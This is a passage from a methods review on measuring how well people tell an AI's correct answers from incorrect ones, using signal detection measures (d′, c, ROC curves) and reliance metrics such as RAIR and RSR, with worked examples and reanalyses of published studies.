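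Longer tests need fewer corrections, and those corrections have less effect. Regression models can also estimate discrimination and bias for all students together, without correcting any one student's rates. Robson and colleagues recommend that researchers choose a method before seeing the data and report which one they chose.

### When the curves have different widths

The formula for d′ assumes that impressions of correct and incorrect answers vary equally, but they may not. A chatbot's errors can range from absurd claims to slips that only a specialist would notice, while most of its correct answers might look similar. Or correct answers might vary more, because some state familiar facts and others sound implausible.

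If the widths differ, moving the threshold changes d′ as well as c. Suppose impressions of incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1, impressions of correct answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, and the averages are 1 apart. With the threshold midway between the averages, students accept 66% of correct answers and 31% of incorrect ones, and d′ is 0.9. If a warning raises the threshold by 1, they accept 34% and 7%, and d′ is 1.1. The warning only made students more cautious, but d′ rose by 0.2 as if their discrimination had improved. If the standard deviations are swapped, the same warning lowers d′ from 0.9 to 0.7.

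One measure that allows for unequal widths is d_a:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here, s is the width of the curve for incorrect answers divided by the width of the curve for correct ones. In the example where correct answers vary more, s is 0.8 and d_a is about 0.88 both before and after the warning. If s is 1, d_a equals d′.

Researchers can't estimate s from a single hit rate and false-alarm rate, because any such pair fits curves of equal width perfectly. They need several points on the ROC curve. If they plot z(H) against z(F), the points should lie on a straight line with slope s.

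### Getting a whole curve from confidence ratings

One way to find several points is to have people judge answers repeatedly under instructions to be strict, neutral or lenient. It is usually quicker to ask how confident they are that each answer is correct. Suppose students rate 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers from 1 (surely wrong) to 4 (surely right):

| Rating | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
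|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 | 7 |
| 3 | 38 | 24 |
| 2 | 24 | 38 |
| 1 | 7 | 31 |

If we count only a 4 as acceptance, students accept 31% of correct answers and 7% of incorrect ones. Counting 3 and 4 gives 69% and 31%, and counting 2, 3 and 4 gives 93% and 69%. These are the same three points as in the earlier table, but here they all come from one test.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarises discrimination across all the cut-offs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect discrimination. Joining the points in this example with straight lines gives an area of 0.74, slightly less than the 0.76 under the smooth curve for a d′ of 1. The area doesn't depend on the shape or width of the bell curves, so ROC curves are useful for reanalysing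 earlier studies, including those of misinformation training.

The area can also change when students are no better or worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. If a warning made every student lower each rating by one step, answers already rated 1 would stay at 1. In the example, more correct and incorrect answers would then share the lowest rating, and the area would fall from 0.74 to 0.71. In Robson and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, the experts' area rose slightly as they became more cautious. A scale with more steps, and with room left at both ends, makes such effects smaller.

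Ratings also aren't decisions, since a student might rate an answer as doubtful and hand it in anyway. Robson and colleagues' fingerprint study captured both with a 12-point scale on which 1 to 6 counted as "different" and 7 to 12 as "same". A similar scale from "certainly reject" to "certainly accept" would give researchers each student's decisions as well as a full ROC curve.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used ratings to measure how well people could tell a language model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. People's estimates gave an average area under the ROC curve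 of between 0.59 and 0.60 for each model, which corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.3. The models' own probabilities for their answers gave areas of 0.75 to 0.78. The models' internal confidence therefore contained information about which answers were wrong that readers didn't get from the explanations.

Across the study's multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. When their answers differed from the model's, participants were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. The questions were hard for people without specialist knowledge, so the results may understate how well people discriminate on familiar subjects.

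A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average area was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when participants saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". The statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference.

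Steyvers and colleagues then used the same data to simulate explanations that sounded confident only when the model's internal confidence was high. They kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, and both discrimination and calibration improved compared with the first experiment.

### What counts as the signal

Before comparing d′ or c across studies, readers need to check what each study counts as the signal. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) focus on people whose job is to catch a system's mistakes, so they treat an AI error as the signal. Sensitivity is then how well people detect errors, and response bias is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. They include unfair outputs among the errors and point out that researchers must then choose a standard of fairness. *Keeping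 an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, likewise describes monitoring as a search for signs of risk or problematic behaviour, and notes that poor interfaces or too little time can prevent people from noticing them.

If people must either accept or reject every output, treating errors rather than correct answers as the signal reverses the sign of c but does not change d′. The warned class accepts 31% of correct answers and 7% of incorrect ones. With errors as the signal, its hit rate is 93%, the share of incorrect answers it rejects, and its false-alarm rate is 69%, the share of correct answers it rejects. Its d′ is still 1, but its c changes from 1 to −1. Researchers studying oversight might call these students liberal because they readily report errors, while researchers studying reliance would call them conservative because they are reluctant to accept answers.

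What d′ measures depends on what counts as the signal. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) counted an AI teammate as the signal. Their 786 participants worked in small online groups and then judged whether their teammates were human. Participants identified 31.7% of AI teammates as AI and mistook 27.6% of human teammates for AI, which gave a d′ of 0.12, not reliably different from 0. This d′ does not measure whether participants could tell an AI's correct statements from its incorrect ones. The researchers found no reliable link between participants' AI literacy and their individual d′ scores, but each participant judged only two teammates, far too few to measure one person's discrimination well.

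In many studies of AI-assisted decisions, the signal is a fact about the world, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, so d′ measures how well the person and the AI perform together. Suppose an AI system correctly classifies 70% of scans with a tumour and 70% of scans without one, and a doctor follows it every time. The doctor's d′ for detecting tumours is about 1.05, but their d′ for telling correct advice from incorrect advice is 0, because they accept all of it.

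Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used a definition of this kind. They asked 290 people in the United Kingdom whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, and treated the theme's presence as the signal. A control group had no AI assistance. Three groups saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but saw no recommendation. Everyone judged ten sets with feedback and then ten without.

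The groups differed significantly in their thresholds (c), but not in overall accuracy or d′. The control group had a c of about 1.16, so its members were very reluctant to report that a theme was present. In the groups that saw recommendations, c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation didn't differ significantly from the control group. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their thresholds were no different. Comparing only accuracy would have missed the change in the kinds of mistakes people made. If d′ were 1, for example, lowering c from 1.16 to 0.82 would increase the share of present themes that people correctly reported from 25% to 37%, and the share of absent themes that they wrongly reported from 5% to 9%.

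Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias and warn that it could lead to false accusations in forensic work. But the shift brought people closer to the neutral value of 0, so whether it did harm depends on how much worse a false alarm is than a miss. The estimates are also uncertain. Each phase had ten sets, so many people probably had extreme rates, and Benk and Miller don't describe how they handled those rates.

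The lower c also doesn't necessarily mean that people settled for weaker evidence, which is what Benk and Miller conclude. If the AI said that a theme was present more often than the participants would have, simply following it some of the time would lower their c. Researchers would have to score the same decisions again, with correct advice as the signal, to find out whether the recommendations changed how readily people accepted AI advice or how well they judged it.

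## Using relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance without mixing the two effects

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two rates in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), for studies that ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Either rate alone can rise merely because people have become more willing to change their minds (RAIR) or less willing (RSR), but the two together can separate discrimination from response bias.

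### How the two rates work

A person answers a question, sees the AI's advice and answers again. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The last column of the table shows an older classification that ignores the first answer, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Schemmer and colleagues' term | Traditional view |
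|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Not counted | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Not counted | Under-reliance |
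| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not counted | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Not counted | Appropriate reliance |

The formulas use the number of cases of each kind:

RAIR = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + under-reliance)

RSR = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

Suppose a student is wrong on 10 questions that the AI gets right, and switches to the AI's answer on 6 of them. The student's RAIR is 60%. If the student is also right on 15 questions that the AI gets wrong, and keeps the right answer on 9 of them, their RSR is also 60%. Perfect use of advice would give 100% on both, but Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will reach this in practice, partly because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to detect.

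Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance leave out cases where the student's first answer matches the AI's, because a student who keeps that answer may or may not have relied on the AI. A student who changes it isn't relying on the AI or on their own first judgment.

Including these cases can make someone who ignores the AI look discerning. For example, a student might answer 60% of two-option questions correctly without ever reading the AI's advice, which is right half the time. If the student's mistakes are independent of the AI's, the student's answers will match 60% of the AI's correct answers and 40% of its incorrect ones. Scoring each match as an acceptance would give a d′ of about 0.5, which comes entirely from the student's knowledge of the subject. The student's RAIR of 0% and RSR of 100% show that the advice had no effect.

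However, the exclusion leaves out the 20% of questions that this student and the AI both get wrong. A lesson on checking references might teach students to catch AI errors that they would have made themselves, but neither rate would show this improvement. The main test in the specimen design does show it, because students there accept or reject every answer.

### What happens when people switch more often

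Someone who switches to the AI's answer in a random 30% of disagreements will have a RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of about 70%. If they start switching in a random 60% of disagreements, their RAIR will rise to about 60% and their RSR will fall to about 40%. The two rates add up to about 100% both times because the person switches equally often whether the AI is right or wrong. A sum above 100% means people switch more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

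Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) saw both rates move in this way in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. Their 274 participants named birds in photographs, with advice from an AI that was right on 7 of 12 pictures. Participants who saw only the AI's answer had an average RAIR of 41.1% and an RSR of 88.8%. Those who also saw similar pictures with the important features highlighted had an average RAIR of 50.4% and an RSR of 72.7%. Reporting only RAIR would make these explanations look helpful, because it leaves out how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice, which was 27.3% of the time with the explanations and 11.2% without them. Casolin and colleagues concluded that explanations containing examples increased reliance on incorrect advice, and found no evidence that any of their explanations improved reliance.

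For questions with two possible answers, d′ and c can be calculated from RAIR and RSR. The following derivation is not in Schemmer and colleagues' paper, but it uses only their definitions and the signal detection formulas.

If there are two possible answers and the person disagrees with the AI, exactly one of them is right. Let correct advice be the signal, and let switching to the AI's answer count as accepting it. RAIR is then the share of correct advice that the person accepts, which is the hit rate. RSR is the share of incorrect advice that the person rejects, so 1 − RSR is the false-alarm rate. Because z(1 − p) = −z(p), the formulas become:

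d′ = z(RAIR) − z(1 − RSR) = z(RAIR) + z(RSR)

c = −½[z(RAIR) + z(1 − RSR)] = ½[z(RSR) − z(RAIR)]

Suppose a class has a RAIR of 0.60 and an RSR of 0.60 before a lesson on chatbot errors, and 0.40 and 0.78 afterward:

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| RSR | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| d′ | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| c | 0.00 | 0.51 |

The students have become less willing to switch to the AI's answer, but they are no better at telling when it is right. They now reject 60% of the correct advice that could have fixed their mistakes, up from 40%. Researchers who report only resistance to wrong advice could still claim an 18-point improvement in self-reliance.

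This d′ covers only disagreements, so it can't be compared with a d′ from a test in which people accept or reject every output. It also partly measures self-knowledge, because when there are only two possible answers, deciding that the AI is wrong is the same as deciding that your own answer is right. A student who knows when they are guessing can score well without any insight into the AI.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of signal detection model to measure separately how well people distinguish correct from incorrect advice and how readily they follow advice in general. The ten datasets it analyses cover tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted correct advice 34% of the time and kept their own correct answer against wrong advice 80% of the time. By the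 formulas above, these rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63.

Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure where a person and the AI answer independently, and a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and against it 47% of the time when it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.48 and a c of about −0.31. The tiebreakers separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones about as well as the people who received advice, but were far more inclined to side with it.

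The tiebreak procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall than ordinary advice. Berger and colleagues attribute the difference to poor discrimination and underuse of the advice. Judging by these averages, underuse explains most of it.

### Schemmer and colleagues' experiment on explanations

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people recruited online, one of whom they later excluded. Participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict on each and could then change their answer. One group saw only the verdict, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI most. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on exactly half.

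| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.59% | 38.87% |
| RSR | 71.87% | 69.45% |
| d′ (calculated from the group averages) | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| c (calculated from the group averages) | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.50% | 53.85% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.94% | 56.30% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

In the verdict-only group, participants switched after 29.6% of the correct advice that contradicted them and after 28.1% of the incorrect advice. These similar rates suggest that they kept most of their right answers because they kept most of their answers, right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the group's high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. They also suspect that giving a first answer anchored people to it, which would raise c.

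The explanations raised RAIR by 9.3 points (p = 0.05), while the 2.4-point fall in RSR was not statistically significant (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues argue that people weren't simply relying on the AI more, because this would have reduced RSR significantly as well. But the non-significant fall doesn't rule that out. If discrimination had stayed the same, a shift in response bias large enough to produce the higher RAIR would have lowered RSR by about 9 points, to 63%. The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −10 to +5 points for the change in RSR, which includes a fall of that size.

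The accuracy results support their argument better. After seeing advice, the verdict-only group became 1.56 points less accurate and the explanation group 2.45 points more accurate, a significant difference (p = 0.02). Because the AI was right half the time, switching more often at random would have improved accuracy little or not at all. However, the explanation group had also started 1.65 points lower, which accounts for about two fifths of the difference, and the groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. The experiment is therefore some evidence that the explanations improved discrimination from almost none to a little.

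The d′ values in the table are approximate because they come from group rates, which can make d′ too low when some people switch much more readily than others. A proper reanalysis would need each participant's decisions.

Trust questionnaire scores followed the pattern expected of a measure of response bias. People who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. Both relationships were statistically significant but small, with standardised coefficients of nearly equal size (0.06 and −0.05). People answered the trust questions after the task, so their trust may partly reflect how often they had just followed the AI. The explanations didn't detectably change trust, so a study that used only the questionnaire would have missed their effect on RAIR.

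### Few cases per person

In this experiment, first answers were about 55% accurate and the AI was right on 8 of 16 reviews, so a typical participant would have had only about 4 cases that counted toward RAIR and 4 toward RSR. Someone who switches in 30% of disagreements has a 24% chance of never switching in 4 cases. With 4 cases of each kind, about 43% of such people will have a rate of exactly 0% or 100% on at least one measure, and their d′ will be infinite without a correction.

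Some people have no cases from which to calculate RAIR or RSR. A participant in Casolin and colleagues' experiment who could name 80% of the birds had about a one-in-five chance of making no mistakes on the 7 pictures that the AI got right, and their RAIR would then be 0 divided by 0. Casolin and colleagues set such scores to 50%, which they describe as neither appropriate nor inappropriate reliance. The log-linear rule also gives 50% when there are no cases, but 50% isn't neutral in a group whose average RSR is 89%. Participants are most likely to be assigned a RAIR of 50% if they are among the most accurate, and an RSR of 50% if they are among the least accurate.

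Researchers can avoid missing scores by pooling everyone's cases, but then the people with the most eligible cases count the most. Casolin and colleagues illustrate this with two participants, one who always ignores correct advice and one who always takes it. If each makes one mistake that the AI could fix, the pooled RAIR is 50%. If the participant who takes advice makes two such mistakes, it rises to 67%, even though neither participant has changed how they respond to advice. A regression model that allows for differences between people and between questions uses all the cases without filling in missing scores or letting a few people dominate the result.

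At the accuracy rates assumed earlier, the 12 first answers in the specimen design give each student only two or three cases for RAIR and three or four for RSR. That is enough to compare groups of 200, but far too few to measure one student's reliance precisely.

### More than two answers

If a question has four possible answers, the student and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. A student who switches from one wrong answer to the AI's different wrong answer has relied on incorrect advice, but the case counts toward neither RAIR nor RSR. Suppose students are right 60% of the time and the AI 50% of the time, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options. Then about 13% of questions produce this kind of disagreement, compared with 20% that count toward RAIR and 30% that count toward RSR.

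A student who was right may also react to wrong advice by changing to a third answer, which lowers RSR even though the student didn't follow the AI. For both reasons, 1 − RSR is no longer exactly the false-alarm rate, and the formulas for d′ and c are only approximate. They would apply only loosely to the earlier experiment in which people chose between a cold, influenza and dengue.

It is safer to count how often the person switches to the AI's answer, separately for disagreements where the AI was right and those where it was wrong. These are true hit and false-alarm rates for any number of answer options. With more than two options, the person's first answer may also be wrong when the AI is wrong. The proportion of such cases still matters, since people may be more willing to abandon a wrong answer than a right one.

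### Training that changes the first answers

The most serious problem for studies of AI education is that a lesson can change the answers students give before they see the advice. The lesson then also changes which questions count toward each measure, so the trained and untrained groups are no longer compared on the same cases.

Suppose a class makes 100 mistakes on questions that the AI gets right, 50 of them careless slips and 50 on hard questions. Students switch to the AI's answer after 80% of the slips, because the right answer is obvious once they see it, and after 40% of the mistakes on hard questions. Their RAIR is 60%. A lesson then teaches them to work more carefully, so they avoid 40 of the slips. They still switch after 80% of the remaining slips and 40% of the mistakes on hard questions. Their RAIR falls to 28 out of 60, or 47%, even though they respond to advice as they did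 before.

RSR can shift in the same way. If the lesson helps students get more questions right on their own, those questions now count toward RSR whenever the AI is wrong. If students hold these new answers less firmly than their old ones, RSR will fall. Random assignment doesn't prevent either problem, because it makes the groups alike before the lesson, and students give their first answers after the lesson.

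Researchers should therefore report the accuracy of first answers and the number of eligible cases in each group. If these differ, comparing the groups question by question removes part of the distortion. In a stronger design, researchers collect everyone's first answers before the lesson. After it, each student sees their earlier answer beside the AI's and chooses between them. The lesson then can't affect which cases count, although some students may no longer believe what they wrote.

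### Which measures researchers use

Schemmer and colleagues' approach has spread quickly. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 are based on this view of appropriate reliance and 10 on the traditional one. RAIR appears in 10 studies and RSR in 9. The study that reported RAIR without RSR also reported over-reliance. Six of the 10 studies that used RAIR included tasks with more than two possible answers, so the complications of such tasks are common.

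Five studies report accuracy with initial disagreement, which is the share of disagreements that end in a correct final answer. In a two-option task, this is an average of RAIR and RSR, weighted by how often the AI is right in those disagreements. In the worked example, it falls from 60% to 59% if the AI is right in half of the disagreements, and from 60% to 48% if the AI is right in 80% of them. Like overall accuracy, it can therefore change when only response bias has changed.

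Readers also need to check which denominator each study uses. Raees and Papangelis, in their appendix, define over-reliance as the number of correct first answers that became incorrect because of the AI, divided by all initial disagreements. If RSR is 60%, over-reliance on this measure is 24% when the AI is wrong in 60% of disagreements, and 8% when it is wrong in 20%. Two groups that treat wrong advice identically can therefore get very different scores.

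Twenty of the 22 studies also recruited lay people or crowd workers, who are not the usual audience for AI education. About half included a caveat about giving people tasks outside their expertise. Seven studies simulated the AI instead of using a real system.

### Measuring influence instead

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative in *Under what influence*. They object that RAIR and RSR each use only part of the data, which makes the estimates less precise, and that rates of this kind are hard to interpret. They replace the two rates with odds ratios that use the total number of trials, N:

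Automation bias = [over-reliance / (N − over-reliance)] × [(N − correct self-reliance) / correct self-reliance]

Self-anchoring bias = [under-reliance / (N − under-reliance)] × [(N − correct AI reliance) / correct AI reliance]

An automation bias above 1 means wrong advice misleads people more often than they resist it. A self-anchoring bias above 1 means people reject helpful advice more often than they take it. Casolin and colleagues concluded that an earlier version of these ratios measures the same effects as RSR and RAIR on a different scale.

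Dividing by all the trials doesn't add information about how people treat advice that contradicts them. Suppose people keep 18 right answers after wrong advice and give up 12, so their relative self-reliance is 60%. Automation bias is 0.58 if the study has 60 trials and 0.66 if it has 600, although people behaved identically in the 30 trials where wrong advice contradicted their right answer.

Two of the other measures add to what RAIR and RSR show. The influence index is the increase in agreement with the AI between the first and final answers, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. It shows how far the advice moved people but not how well they used it, because it doesn't depend on whether the AI was right. Appropriate influence is a single score for good use of advice, also corrected for chance. It uses changes in confidence to cover cases where the person initially agreed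 with the AI. In those cases, good use of the advice means becoming more confident if both were right and less confident if both were wrong.

Campagner and colleagues applied the measures to four studies of medical diagnosis. They report a total of 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, but the participants they list for the four studies add up to 314.

| Study | Final agreement with the AI | Automation bias | Self-anchoring bias | Influence index | Appropriate influence |
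|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy (274 people) | 81% | 0.21 | 1.90 | 0.13 | −0.05 |
| Heart traces (21 people) | 79% | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Spine X-rays (7 people) | 72% | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.27 | −0.22 |
| Knee MRI scans (12 people) | 71% | 0.02 | 6.94 | 0.00 | −0.59 |

The radiologists who read knee scans almost never gave up a right answer for wrong advice, but they usually rejected correct advice too. Their two bias scores correspond to an RSR of about 98% and a RAIR of about 13%, which give a d′ of roughly 0.9 and a c of roughly 1.6. They could tell correct advice from incorrect advice to some extent, but were very reluctant to switch. Their appropriate influence score, the lowest in the table, doesn't show this because it combines discrimination and reluctance in one number.

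The X-ray result is harder to interpret. These doctors mostly took correct advice and resisted incorrect advice, yet their appropriate influence is lower than in the endoscopy study, where people rejected helpful advice more often than they took it. This may be because of how the score handles confidence. The chance correction assumes that confidence is equally likely to rise or fall after advice, but it can also stay the same, especially if the doctor was already certain. When an already certain doctor and the AI are both right, the score counts the case as a failure. With only 7 doctors and 12 images, chance may also explain much of the result.

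In a study of AI education, the influence index could help show whether a lesson has changed how far advice moves people, but researchers would also need a measure of discrimination. The choice of summary matters less if researchers publish, for each group, the number of cases in each of the eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. Readers can then calculate RAIR, RSR and both bias scores themselves, along with d′ and c if the questions had two options.

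## When a general shift in reliance helps and when it harms

A lesson that makes students more reluctant to accept AI output, but no better at spotting errors, can still be worth teaching, or it can leave them worse off. This depends on how often the AI is right and how much harm results from accepting wrong output or rejecting correct output.

### The best threshold for a given AI

If accepting an incorrect answer is exactly as bad as rejecting a correct one, students make the fewest mistakes by accepting every answer that is more likely to be correct than not. Let p be the share of the AI's answers that are correct. Under the assumptions behind d′ and c, the best response bias is:

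c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

Before a student reads an answer, the odds that it is correct are p to 1 − p. The student's impression of the answer multiplies those odds by a factor whose natural logarithm (ln) is d′ times the impression's distance above the midpoint between the two curves. At the best threshold, the resulting odds are even, so d′ × c = ln[(1 − p)/p].

If half the answers are correct, the best c is 0. If 80% are correct and d′ is 1, the best c is −1.39, which is very lenient. Suppose a class with a d′ of 1 starts with a c of −1.39, accepting 97% of correct answers and 81% of incorrect ones. If training moves c to 0 and leaves d′ at 1, the students will accept 69% of correct answers and 31% of incorrect ones.

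| Share of the AI's answers that are wrong | Right decisions to accept or reject, before training | Right decisions after training |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 58% | 69% |
| A fifth | 81% | 69% |

The training helps if the AI is right less than about 64% of the time and does harm if it is right more often. If students learn this caution with a chatbot that is right half the time and keep it with one that is right 80% of the time, their share of right decisions with the second chatbot will be 12 percentage points lower than it would have been without the training.

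The best threshold becomes more extreme as discrimination gets weaker. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' first experiment had a d′ of about 0.3. If people like them used an AI that is right 80% of the time, their best c would be −4.6, which in practice means accepting every answer. Even with a d′ of 1, the best threshold gives 81% right decisions, compared with 80% from accepting everything. Raising d′ to 2 would make 89% possible. People who already accept most answers from an accurate AI can therefore gain little from a change in threshold alone.

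### What each mistake costs

The two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. A student who cites a fabricated reference may fail the assignment, while one who rejects a real reference may lose only a few minutes finding another. To account for this, we multiply (1 − p)/p in the formula by the harm of accepting an incorrect answer divided by the harm of rejecting a correct one.

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and accepting an incorrect answer does four times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. The best c is then 0, which is the class's c after the training. For every 100 answers, the students used to accept 16.2 of the 20 incorrect ones and reject 2.4 of the 80 correct ones. They now accept 6.2 incorrect answers and reject 24.7 correct ones. They make more mistakes, but if rejecting a correct answer counts as 1 unit of harm, the total harm has fallen from about 67 units to about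 49. Researchers who call a shift toward caution an improvement are therefore making an assumption about how much harm each kind of mistake does, and they should state it before collecting data.

Students who reject a wrong answer also have to find the right one, unless there are only two options. Suppose the AI is wrong half the time, and students who reject its answer find the right one 40% of the time, whether or not the AI was correct. The training that raised right decisions from 58% to 69% then raises correct final answers only from 53% to 55%. If students find the right answer only 20% of the time, correct final answers fall from 51% to 45%. The training might still be worthwhile if giving no answer is much better than giving a wrong one, as it often is in medicine.

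### How the amount of reliance limits accuracy

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out how accurate people can be when they follow a given share of an AI's recommendations. Their analysis covers an AI that is right more than half the time and tasks with two possible answers, so anyone who overrides a wrong recommendation gets the right answer.

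Suppose the AI is right on 70 of 100 questions and someone follows 20 of its recommendations and overrides the other 80. At best, all 20 are correct and the overrides include all 30 of the AI's errors, so the person gets 50 right. At worst, all 20 are wrong and the person gets 10 right. The table uses Schoeffer and colleagues' formulas to give these limits for other amounts of reliance.

| Recommendations followed | Lowest possible accuracy | Expected accuracy with no discrimination | Highest possible accuracy |
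|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 70% | 40% | 58% | 100% |
| 90% | 60% | 66% | 80% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The highest accuracy people can reach is 100% minus the gap between the share of recommendations they follow and the AI's accuracy. To do better than an AI that is right 70% of the time, they must follow more than 40% of its recommendations. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, they must follow more than 80%. If a warning pushes people below that level, they cannot do better than the AI, however well they choose which recommendations to override.

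The same accuracy can also come from different behaviour. In a hypothetical example from Schoeffer and colleagues, people follow half of this AI's recommendations at random and are right 50% of the time. Two kinds of explanation each raise their accuracy to 60%. With the first, people follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. With the second, they follow 90%, and the 10% they override are all correct, so every override is a mistake. Reporting only accuracy would hide this difference.

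Matching reliance to the AI's accuracy is a poor target for people who discriminate imperfectly between its right and wrong answers. Schoeffer and colleagues call that amount of reliance optimal because a perfect score is possible only there. But as in the earlier calibration example, someone with no discrimination does best by following every recommendation. Even for the class with a d′ of 1 and an AI that is right 80% of the time, the best threshold accepts 94% of the answers.

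Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed two experiments that show this problem. In one, by Liu and colleagues, participants followed 86% or 88% of an AI's recommendations, depending on the type of explanation. The AI was right about 67% of the time, and Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that participants relied on it too much. But participants in the 86% group overrode about 15% of the correct recommendations and 13% of the wrong ones, so they weren't distinguishing between the two at all. They were right 61.5% of the time, and following every recommendation would have raised that to about 67%.

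The other experiment tested explanations of an AI that was right 57.1% of the time. Participants without explanations followed 59.6% of its recommendations and were right 59.5% of the time. Explanations that highlighted gendered features lowered reliance to 56.5%, almost exactly the supposed optimum, but participants' accuracy fell to 58.0%.

Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a score for the quality of reliance. It runs from 0, the lowest accuracy possible for the amount people rely on the AI, to 1, the highest. They intend it to measure how well people tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, but it also changes with response bias. By the table's figures, someone with no discrimination scores 0.3 when following 90% of the recommendations and 0.7 when following 20%. A warning could therefore more than double the score without teaching people anything about which recommendations are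 wrong. The score is safer for comparing groups that rely on the same AI about equally.

In small studies, people can also outperform the AI by luck. If people who can't tell the AI's correct recommendations from its incorrect ones each follow 7 of 10, and the AI is right on 7, about 18% of them will outperform it.

### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, divide the payoff people lose into two parts. One comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the other from following it on the wrong cases. The framework treats each final decision as a choice between the person's own answer and the AI's, and uses four quantities:

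- The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's answer.
- The rational baseline is the average payoff from always following the AI or never following it, whichever is higher.
- The rational benchmark is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always makes the better choice.
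- The mis-reliant rational benchmark is the best average payoff that anyone could get with the person's actual reliance level.

The two losses are:

Reliance loss = (rational benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

Discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual payoff) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

The denominator is the most that a person and an AI can gain by working together. Someone with no losses gains all of it. If the losses add up to more than 1, the person would have done better by always following the AI or by always ignoring it.

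Guo and colleagues define over-reliance as a higher reliance level than the ideal decision-maker's. They reject the usual definition, which is accepting incorrect output, partly because it depends on how decisions turned out. If the AI is right 90% of the time on a type of question and the person is right 10% of the time, following the AI is the sensible choice, even though one answer in ten will count as over-reliance under the usual definition.

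They also argue that the usual definition leads to contradictions. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 disagreements on two-option questions, and someone follows it in a random 90. On average, this person accepts 18 incorrect answers and rejects 8 correct ones, and so gets 74 right. Most of these mistakes count as over-reliance in the usual sense. Yet the person would get 80 right by always following the AI, and if they can't learn to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones, they can only improve by following it more.

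Their third objection is that the usual definition treats all mistakes alike. Following an AI that was slightly less likely than the person to be right counts the same as following one that was almost certainly wrong.

These objections are strongest against studies that report over-reliance alone. Researchers who compare acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers can measure how well people discriminate between the two without deciding whether each acceptance was sensible at the time. Guo and colleagues' framework also measures how much poor discrimination worsens decisions.

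### A class with both kinds of loss

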